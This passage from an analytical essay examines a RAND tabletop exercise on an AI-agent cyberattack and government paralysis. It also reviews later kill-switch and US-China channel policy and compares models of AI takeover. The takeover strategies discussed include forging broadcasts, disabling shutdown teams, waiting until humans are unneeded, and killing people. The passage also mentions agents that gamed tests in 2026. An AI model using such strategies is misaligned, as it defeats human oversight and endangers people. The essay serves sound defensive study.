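In every run, players wanted to shut down the riskiest machines but doubted that the government could do so selectively. It would need to know which systems were in use, which were vulnerable and who operated them. It would then have to reach many companies, some of them abroad, at short notice. In June 2026, the government got two AI models withdrawn within hours, but it only had to contact one company. Water pumps and delivery robots have thousands of owners, and shutting down the wrong machines would add to the damage from the attack.

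Players also asked which infrastructure to unplug first. They had no better starting point than the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors, which includes energy but doesn't help anyone decide which power station to disconnect.

A shutdown command may not work on a machine that the attacker already controls, so some players wanted physical switches built into the machines. In two runs, players worried that putting shutdown switches in many networked products could harm security and civil rights. Switches that could all be operated remotely would also create a new common-cause failure, since an attacker who got control of them could turn everything off at once.

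Some of the players' wishes conflicted. In every run, at least some players wanted to keep developing AI for cyberdefense during the attack, which would require data centers that others might want to isolate. Two groups discussed what civilians should do. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

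One group pointed out that the agents would probably have broken into much of the world's telecommunications, so the government might have no reliable way to coordinate its response. The group wanted a secure way to communicate without the ordinary networks.

### How far to trust four scripted runs

The exercise did not test whether a government could still work after an attack on its communications. The players could talk freely, received honest briefings and advised a president who was still in charge. An AI trying to paralyze a government would attack those conditions. It might, for example, forge an intelligence report or impersonate an official who missed the meeting. The exercise therefore provides evidence about hesitation, which an AI could exploit, but little evidence about paralysis itself. In other ways the game was harder than a real crisis, because real officials would have large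 staffs and more than two hours.

The exercise's design also partly produced its main finding. RAND hid the attacker's identity and invited players to discuss it, so attribution was bound to come up. The finding that the preferred responses were incompatible is more informative, though RAND had prepared some of the options players considered.

RAND analysts took notes and picked out the important issues afterwards. They published no votes, so we can't tell how many players supported each measure. Four runs are also too few to show that an issue would nearly always come up, since one that came up in only half of such meetings would have a 6% chance of appearing in all four. Players could also ask for new capabilities without paying for them, so a long list of requests doesn't show which ones a government should fund.

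Nobody played the attacker, either. In *Red Kraken*, by contrast, a war game run by the Washington think tank CSIS, the American team spread its defenses across traditional infrastructure and newer AI systems. The team playing China concentrated its first attack on West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days, while railways and aviation kept running. An opponent who looks for weak points tests a defense better than a script does, although the game's rules still determined how much damage each attack caused.

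The attack in the Robot Insurgency scenario succeeded because RAND wrote it that way, so the exercise can't show how likely such an attack is or whether it would work. Publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations, which gives some reason to doubt that it would. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) identifies three characteristics that have confined most of these operations to tactical uses, and expects AI to change all three, though not equally.

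### Where players got stuck in other exercises

Robot Insurgency is part of a larger series. Rich Girven of RAND reports that the team ran 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios, including Cyber Surprise. The purpose was to prepare for crises rather than predict them.

Two of the other scenarios involved very different problems. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players responded to a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), players faced a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that RAND Europe ran with partners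 in three countries.

| Exercise | Size | Crisis | Something players needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 runs, 50 players | A cyberattack of unknown origin, later traced to AI agents | Quick attribution |
| Two Moonshots | 6 runs | China starts a $200 billion AGI project and an American company says it already has AGI | A credible way to check technical claims |
| Viral Uplift | 10 runs, 119 players | Accidental release of an AI-designed virus | Early warning |
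| European exercises | 3 runs, 15 to 20 players each | Criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks | Agreement on what counts as a national crisis |

In all four, players wanted better information before they committed themselves, but they needed different kinds of information.

The European exercises are the best check on Robot Insurgency because their players were all senior officials, from Germany, the Netherlands and France. They played cabinet members while criminals exploited FlowGPT, a fictional model from a publicly funded developer. The officials knew about the criminals, so attribution was not the main difficulty, but they still lost time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem. They depended on what the developer chose to tell them, and acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. In the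 second turn, a rival model that anyone could download offered the same abilities with few safeguards, and the government lost the leverage it had over a single developer.

Better attribution would therefore remove only one cause of delay. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that real plans lacked a definition of loss of control shared by governments and developers, and a clear threshold for starting an emergency response. The European officials found the same gap in their game. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem, so time spent arguing over definitions could make containment less likely to succeed. They recommend agreeing on criteria beforehand, holding regular drills, and considering mandatory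 incident reporting.

A US Army exercise raised the opposite worry, that humans might decide too slowly even when everyone knows who the enemy is. Breaking Defense reports that executives from 14 technology companies took part in a scenario set in 2027 where an enemy's AI attacks Army networks and adapts to the defenses, arguably faster than people can react. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber advisor, suggested that a different level of human involvement might be acceptable in wartime. But an AI needs broad permissions to defend networks without waiting for approval, and the Robot Insurgency players spent much of their time trying to take control away from AI.

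RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* uses interviews and five tabletop exercises to identify what businesses and civil society could do under existing laws. They could manage technical risks in the systems they run, reward safer products through the market, and help keep public trust during periods of change. If some of these groups could act on their own, a deadlocked cabinet would do less harm, but companies can't negotiate with China or decide whether an attack is an act of war.

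### What governments have done since

In every run of Robot Insurgency, players wanted a back channel to China for discussing a rogue AI. The US and Chinese governments agreed to something similar in September 2026, when they promised to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed the plan in a November speech (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026) but gave no start date (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026). A week later, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

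After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The agreement could make an accidental war less likely, but it would not help either side work out who was behind an attack. Even a working channel between them would be hard to trust, because a country that had launched a cyberattack could use it to blame a runaway AI.

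The players also wanted a detailed response plan. In October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting and recovering from incidents with rogue AI agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). The government's general plan for cyberattacks dates from 2016, and a draft update has been public since December 2024, according to Newsweek's *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*. The draft rates incidents on a scale from zero to five by their likely consequences. The highest level, "black", means an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives. Officials could use such a scale before they knew who was attacking, which would have helped in both the American and the European exercises.

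Progress on shutdown powers has been slower. In July 2026, Democratic congressman Ted Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026)). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)). It had not passed by late November, when Lieu was trying to get it through before the new Congress (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)).

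The bill would give the government a clearer way to stop a developer's model, but not a compromised water pump. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. Developers of downloadable models also can't recall copies that already run on other people's computers.

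*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are also planning for what might follow a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Much of this planning concerns public anger and the laws Congress might pass. OpenAI says its exercises cover a range of scenarios and that it does not treat them as inevitable.

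The US government also hasn't settled how companies should report AI-powered attacks to it. A White House task force has discussed getting critical industries to report them, but the law that supports sharing this information was due to expire in December (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). The task force does not include the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which could make it harder to work with infrastructure operators, according to experts interviewed for *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026). The Robot Insurgency players expected to depend on those operators for information about what the AI was doing. Even when a company reports a problem, ordinary channels can be slow, as they were after the Medicare breach in Australia.

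## What rival models of AI takeover predict

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise opened with a sudden attack on many systems at once, which is roughly how strategic paralysis would begin. Other researchers expect AI to gain power by recruiting human allies, staging something like a coup, or slowly making people unnecessary. Paralysis is useful as a separate model only if it predicts something the rival models don't.

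### Conquest with local allies

*Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a 2020 talk in which Daniel Kokotajlo summarized an earlier essay, disputes the idea that an AI would need almost godlike technology to take over. Many people assume it would, because an AI would probably start in a laboratory with little money and no army, and they think it would have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo gives three examples from the early sixteenth century: Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec Empire, Francisco Pizarro conquered the Inca Empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

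Kokotajlo would have expected forces like those of Cortés and Pizarro to beat an enemy perhaps ten times their size, but they defeated empires about ten thousand times larger. Their weapons were better, but not overwhelmingly so. Their guns took so long to reload that they mostly fought with swords, and many Spaniards exchanged their metal armor for Aztec cloth armor. Kokotajlo thinks experience also gave them an advantage in strategy and diplomacy. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could copy Cortés's method of taking the emperor prisoner.

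In this model, takeover is "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". The attacker wins one small fight, others join because they expect it to keep winning, and their soldiers help with the next fight. If each victory doubles the attacker's strength, fourteen victories multiply it by more than 16,000. But an attacker with a 90% chance of winning each fight has only a 23% chance of winning all fourteen. Its odds probably improve as it grows, so defenders would have their best chance of stopping it at the start.

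Readers of the essay objected that the conquests succeeded mainly because of disease. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and the succession led to a civil war. Europeans also failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, when quinine protected them from malaria. Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help the Portuguese in the Indian Ocean, and that the Spaniards would have been hopelessly outnumbered even if smallpox had killed 90% of their opponents. He added a warning that his conclusion might apply only in times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long histories.

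Much of this disagreement is about how much strength a society keeps after losing most of its people. Kokotajlo assumed that a society would keep about a tenth of its strength after losing 90% of its people. One critic thought it would keep far less, because nobody would be left to pass on orders. If the critic is right, smallpox paralyzed these empires by accident, and the conquests support the paralysis model at least as well as Kokotajlo's. The timing supports Kokotajlo more in Mexico, where Cortés had found important allies before the epidemic reached the Aztecs, than in Peru, where the civil war had divided the empire before Pizarro attacked.

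The other main objection concerned native armies. The peoples of Mexico were often enemies and looked for partners against the strongest local power, and the Spaniards left many local rulers in place for years. Kokotajlo agreed that allies were essential, and said they made up 98% of Cortés's army even before the Aztecs fell. Some of these allies probably thought they were using the Spaniards. The objection therefore supports the model, but it undermines the claim that a few hundred men conquered an empire.

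Kokotajlo also didn't know how many similar attempts had failed. He guessed that about six to twelve expeditions in the Americas had found little and starved, and he had no count of failed attacks on large states elsewhere. His cases show that a small force can sometimes conquer a large society, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

Applied to AI, the model suggests a conflict between people who have AI advisers and people who don't. The side with advisers wins, and by then the advisers make the decisions. Paralysis works in almost the opposite way, because it disables a government instead of steering it. A conqueror who relies on allies needs people who can still organize armies and obey orders, and a captured emperor is useful only while his subjects listen to him.

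### A coup as a contest over expectations

Coup plotters also need other people, but they have only hours to win them over. Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power*, studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. He saw a coup as a coordination game, rather than a battle won by the stronger side or an election won by the more popular one. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that in such a game, each person wants to do what everyone else is doing. Officers join the side they expect to win because supporting the loser is dangerous for them and their soldiers.

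Suppose that ending up on the losing side would cost an officer 10, and that the officer's loyalty to the government is worth 2. If p is the officer's estimate of the chance that the coup will succeed, joining is better when

10 × (1 − p) < 10 × p − 2

which means when p is above 60%. An officer who dislikes the coup will therefore still join it if success looks likely enough. If thousands of officers reason like this, convincing them that the coup has succeeded can make it succeed.

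This is why plotters seize television and radio stations. In an interview for On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh said they should take over one major station, shut down the others and announce they have already won. A public broadcast works better than private messages because everyone who sees it knows the others have seen it too. A general who appears in person is more convincing, since viewers assume nobody would take that risk without expecting to win. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters had a newscaster read an anonymous statement, and President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan spoke on a channel they had failed to shut down.

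The side that is stronger on paper can lose. The plotters of the 1991 Soviet coup attempt had the support of the top military officers and far more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the opposition. According to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), Yeltsin's side spread misinformation that soldiers were deserting the plotters in great numbers. The plotters began to doubt that their troops would obey, and called off an attack on the parliament building.

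Orbach accepts the general theory but thinks Singh dismissed ideology too quickly. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and the sample leaves out coups before 1950. In Japan in 1936, some senior officers were ready to support a revolt until the emperor, whom they considered divine, ordered the army to crush it. In the example above, if an officer's loyalty were worth 10 instead of 2, joining would not be the better choice even if the coup were certain to succeed. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that several coups failed even though the plotters controlled national broadcasting. In one of Singh's own cases, from Ghana in 1967, loyal officers arrested the plotters.

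Plotters would spoil their own coup if they disrupted communications too much. They want some confusion at first about who is in charge, but then they need everyone to receive the same message. If every channel went dead, officers would have to guess what the others were doing, and many would wait, which would be enough for an attacker seeking paralysis.

An AI could forge a broadcast by a familiar general, but the real general might then appear elsewhere and expose the forgery. Powell and Thyne (2011) define coup plotters as elites within the state, and an AI would lack that standing. Davidson and colleagues fear that AI systems could replace the staff whom plotters now have to persuade, in which case standing would matter less.

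### Losing influence without an attack

In the third model, nobody has to plan a takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mainly because these institutions depend on human work. Shops sell coffee to ordinary people because those people earn money from employers who need them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and an official can refuse an order. Governments that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less.

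AI could remove this dependence in one area after another. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to companies that didn't, and governments would fear falling behind other governments. The effects in one area would also spread to others. If people lost their jobs, the state could support them by taxing AI companies, but they would then depend on a state that didn't depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues think that limits on AI would mostly delay these changes, because each limit costs money, which gives someone a reason to avoid it.

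People might not notice their shrinking share of the economy for a long time, since they could still be getting richer. If human incomes grow by 2% a year while the whole economy grows by 10%, then after 30 years people have 81% more income, but their share of the economy has fallen to about a tenth of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford basic needs.

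Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that such scenarios include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would slow them down. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, and the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a major conflict before the AI exists. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline but a weaker reason to expect people to keep control, because Jedlička uses historical comparisons to show that events could branch in many directions, not that resistance would win.

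Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to weaken as people lose the means to make it effective. For example, a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it early. So the disagreement is largely about timing. If people object strongly while employers and armies still need them, they can probably change the outcome, but the same protest 20 years later might not work.

### Systems that fail together and an AI that waits

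*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a slow decline followed by a sudden one. In the slow part, AI gets better at achieving goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crimes, than at achieving the goals people really care about, such as preventing crime. Meanwhile, training produces some systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well to gain people's trust.

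In Christiano's scenario, society eventually depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Influence-seeking systems then have less reason to behave well, because their influence depends more on their position after a collapse than on their reputation before it. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack makes a few systems fail, the disruption pushes others into situations they were not trained for, and frightened people make further mistakes. Christiano also imagines a quieter version, in which military leaders issue an order and it isn't carried out.

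A cascade of accidents and opportunism comes closest to paralysis because it involves common-cause failure and a sudden loss of control, but nobody chooses the targets. An attacker trying to paralyze people would disable the teams that could shut it down and protect its own electricity supply. In a cascade, the most automated and fragile systems would fail first, and that could easily cut off the AI systems' own electricity.

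AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in 2025, has an AI that plans carefully without becoming paralyzed. In its "race" ending, an American company's AI could plausibly launch an open coup in late 2027. But people could probably still "pull the plug", so it keeps giving officials excellent advice and gains more authority. By the end of 2028, AI-run factories are making a million robots a month. The American AI and a Chinese one, both misaligned, then agree on a common successor, which both governments accept as part of a peace deal. In 2030, when the successor no longer needs people, it kills them with biological weapons.

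Until then, almost everything works unusually well. Diseases disappear, the economy booms and people who warned of disaster look foolish. The AI waits until it is beyond Bales's Goldilocks zone, the range of ability in which an AI could beat human institutions but would still need human labor. It therefore has no reason to leave people alive but disorganized.

The scenario compares predicting such an AI to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. It also has an ending in which the company stops using the suspect model and people stay in control. The patient strategy works only if the AI can safely wait. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) starts with two rival companies only a month behind the leader. In such a world, an AI that waited two years might be replaced by a competitor, so it would have more reason to act while it still needed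 people.

### What the models say to look for

| Model | First signs | Speed | Human helpers | Does infrastructure keep working? | Defenses that help most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralysis | Many institutions lose the ability to coordinate at once | Hours or days to disable, much longer to consolidate | Few at first | Partly, with the AI's own needs protected | Independent channels, manual fallback and plans agreed in advance |
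| Conquest with allies | One faction starts winning with AI help | Months or years | Many, and more after each victory | Mostly, away from the fighting | Uniting against the AI before it has many allies |
| Coup | An announcement that power has changed hands | Hours or days | Commanders and officials who switch sides | Yes, including at least one public channel | Quick public refusals by leaders whose identity people can check |
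| Gradual loss of influence | People's share of income and decisions falls | Years or decades | Nearly everyone, through ordinary choices | Yes | Laws, taxes and treaties that protect human influence |
| Christiano's correlated failure | Small automation failures, then a cascade during a crisis | Years of growing dependence, then a rapid collapse | Some sympathizers, but no organized group | No | Less dependence on automation |
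| AI 2027's patient AI | Ambiguous warnings inside the developer | More than two years of waiting, then hours | Many, who think the AI is loyal | Yes, until the attack | Finding misalignment while people can still switch the AI off |

The last column matters most for policy, because a defense against one kind of takeover may do nothing about another. Practicing with AI disconnected would help against paralysis and correlated failure, but it would do little against an AI that disrupts nothing until it can kill everyone. Requiring everyone to wait for verified instructions would make a forged announcement less dangerous, but it could make paralysis worse if no verified instructions arrived.

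### Predictions particular to paralysis

The strategic paralysis model most clearly predicts a sudden loss of coordination, with people and equipment mostly unharmed. It also predicts that emergency communications and the ability to shut AI systems down would fail more often than equally fragile systems irrelevant to resistance. That pattern would be good evidence against an accidental cascade, although investigators might not have the reliable records needed to detect it.

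The model also predicts **recovery unless something prevents it**, as the repair formula implies. None of the rival models makes this prediction in the same form. A failed coup usually collapses as soon as officers expect it to fail, and nothing needs repairing. People who lost influence gradually don't regain it by repairing communications, because their communications never failed.

**Danger that grows with dependence** is a less distinctive prediction, since Christiano expects it too, as do Kulveit and colleagues, but the models involve different kinds of dependence. Suppose one country uses AI for nearly all its work, but its officials have separate radios and regularly practice governing without AI. It is fairly safe from paralysis but badly exposed to gradual disempowerment, because people who could govern in an emergency may still have no influence the rest of the time. A second country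 uses little AI but sends every government message through one network. It could be paralyzed, but its government still needs workers and has to listen to them.

The paralysis model predicts that, across countries, the risk of takeover depends more on the number of independent channels and the time needed for repairs than on the amount of work AI does, while the gradual disempowerment model predicts the opposite. Nobody has the data on AI to make this comparison, though studies of large outages could test part of the claim about repairs.

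### What would count against each model

Most of what people can observe today fits several models equally well. Organizations are buying AI, giving it more access and mostly benefiting from it, as nearly all of these models predict for the early stages. Useful evidence is something that one model makes fairly likely and another makes very unlikely. Suppose someone considers two models equally likely, and an observation has a 90% chance under one and an 80% chance under the other. Making that observation raises the first model's probability only from 50% to 53%. If the chances were 50% and 5%, the first model's probability would rise to 91%.

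The strongest evidence against the paralysis model would be people continuing to act together after losing many shared systems at once. For example, cities that relied heavily on AI might lose it for a week, along with their usual communications, and still agree on priorities and act on them. Hezbollah's village units in 2006 and Iran's provincial commands in 2026 are partial evidence of this kind. They kept fighting, but that required much less agreement than containing an AI would.

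Kokotajlo's model would lose support if AI systems that offered to help one faction regularly caused the others to unite against them, or if systems gained a lot of power without recruiting anyone. Singh's theory would lose support if officials refused to obey usurpers even when sure the usurpers would win, or if control of the public message made no difference to the outcome. The failed 2016 coup in Turkey is only weak evidence against Singh's theory, because the plotters never silenced Erdoğan.

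To test gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major business decisions AI makes, how much of the economy it owns, and how much democratic institutions still affect outcomes. Their model would be wrong, or at least incomplete, if AI did most of the work for decades and governments still changed course when voters wanted them to. Norway offers a small reason for hope because it stayed democratic after finding oil, but it still needed its workers. If Jedlička is right, such a test may never finish, because conflict would interrupt the decline.

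Christiano's cascade would become less plausible if heavily automated societies went through wars and disasters while their AI systems kept doing their jobs. He expected few medium-sized warnings, because people would fix small failures and so remove the signs of a larger problem. A long series of moderate failures that people learned from would be evidence against this prediction. A period without warnings also fits his account, so it would be weak evidence either way.

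An AI that attacked while it still depended on people would count against the patient strategy in AI 2027. The incidents of 2026 already fit that strategy poorly, since agents risked discovery for test scores. But those agents were much weaker than the AI in the scenario, and probably had no long-term plan to protect. In the scenario's summary, everything seems to go well until the AI systems have enough physical power, so the scenario would be very hard to disprove from the outside before the attack. Researchers would have to look inside the models, or test whether systems that misbehave for small rewards become more patient as they improve.

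### Whether the models could be stages of one process

Several of these models fit together in sequence. Christiano's account combines a slow loss of control with a sudden failure. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who suggests that AI could weaken society bit by bit until a single event causes an irreversible collapse. Paralysis could be that event. Ordinary competition would first lead organizations to depend on the same few systems. An AI would then disable the institutions that could stop it and consolidate power through human allies or by announcing a new authority.

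These steps work only in certain orders. An AI that wanted to stage a coup after paralyzing a government would have to restore or preserve a channel that people trusted. If it wanted allies, it would have to leave some groups able to act, and those groups might turn against it. Paralysis fits best in the middle of the process. Before then, people could manage without the systems that failed, and afterward they would have so little influence left that an AI would gain nothing by disrupting them, as is roughly the case in AI 2027 by 2029.

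A combined model in which AI may wait, attack, recruit or persuade can explain almost any event afterwards, so it predicts very little unless it specifies what makes one stage follow another. The version with paralysis as the middle stage makes a testable prediction that a serious attempt would come after shared dependence had become deep but before AI could keep power stations, chip factories and repair work going without people. If AI systems had both the access and the motive to disable human institutions during that period, and none tried, paralysis would probably not be a necessary stage of takeover.
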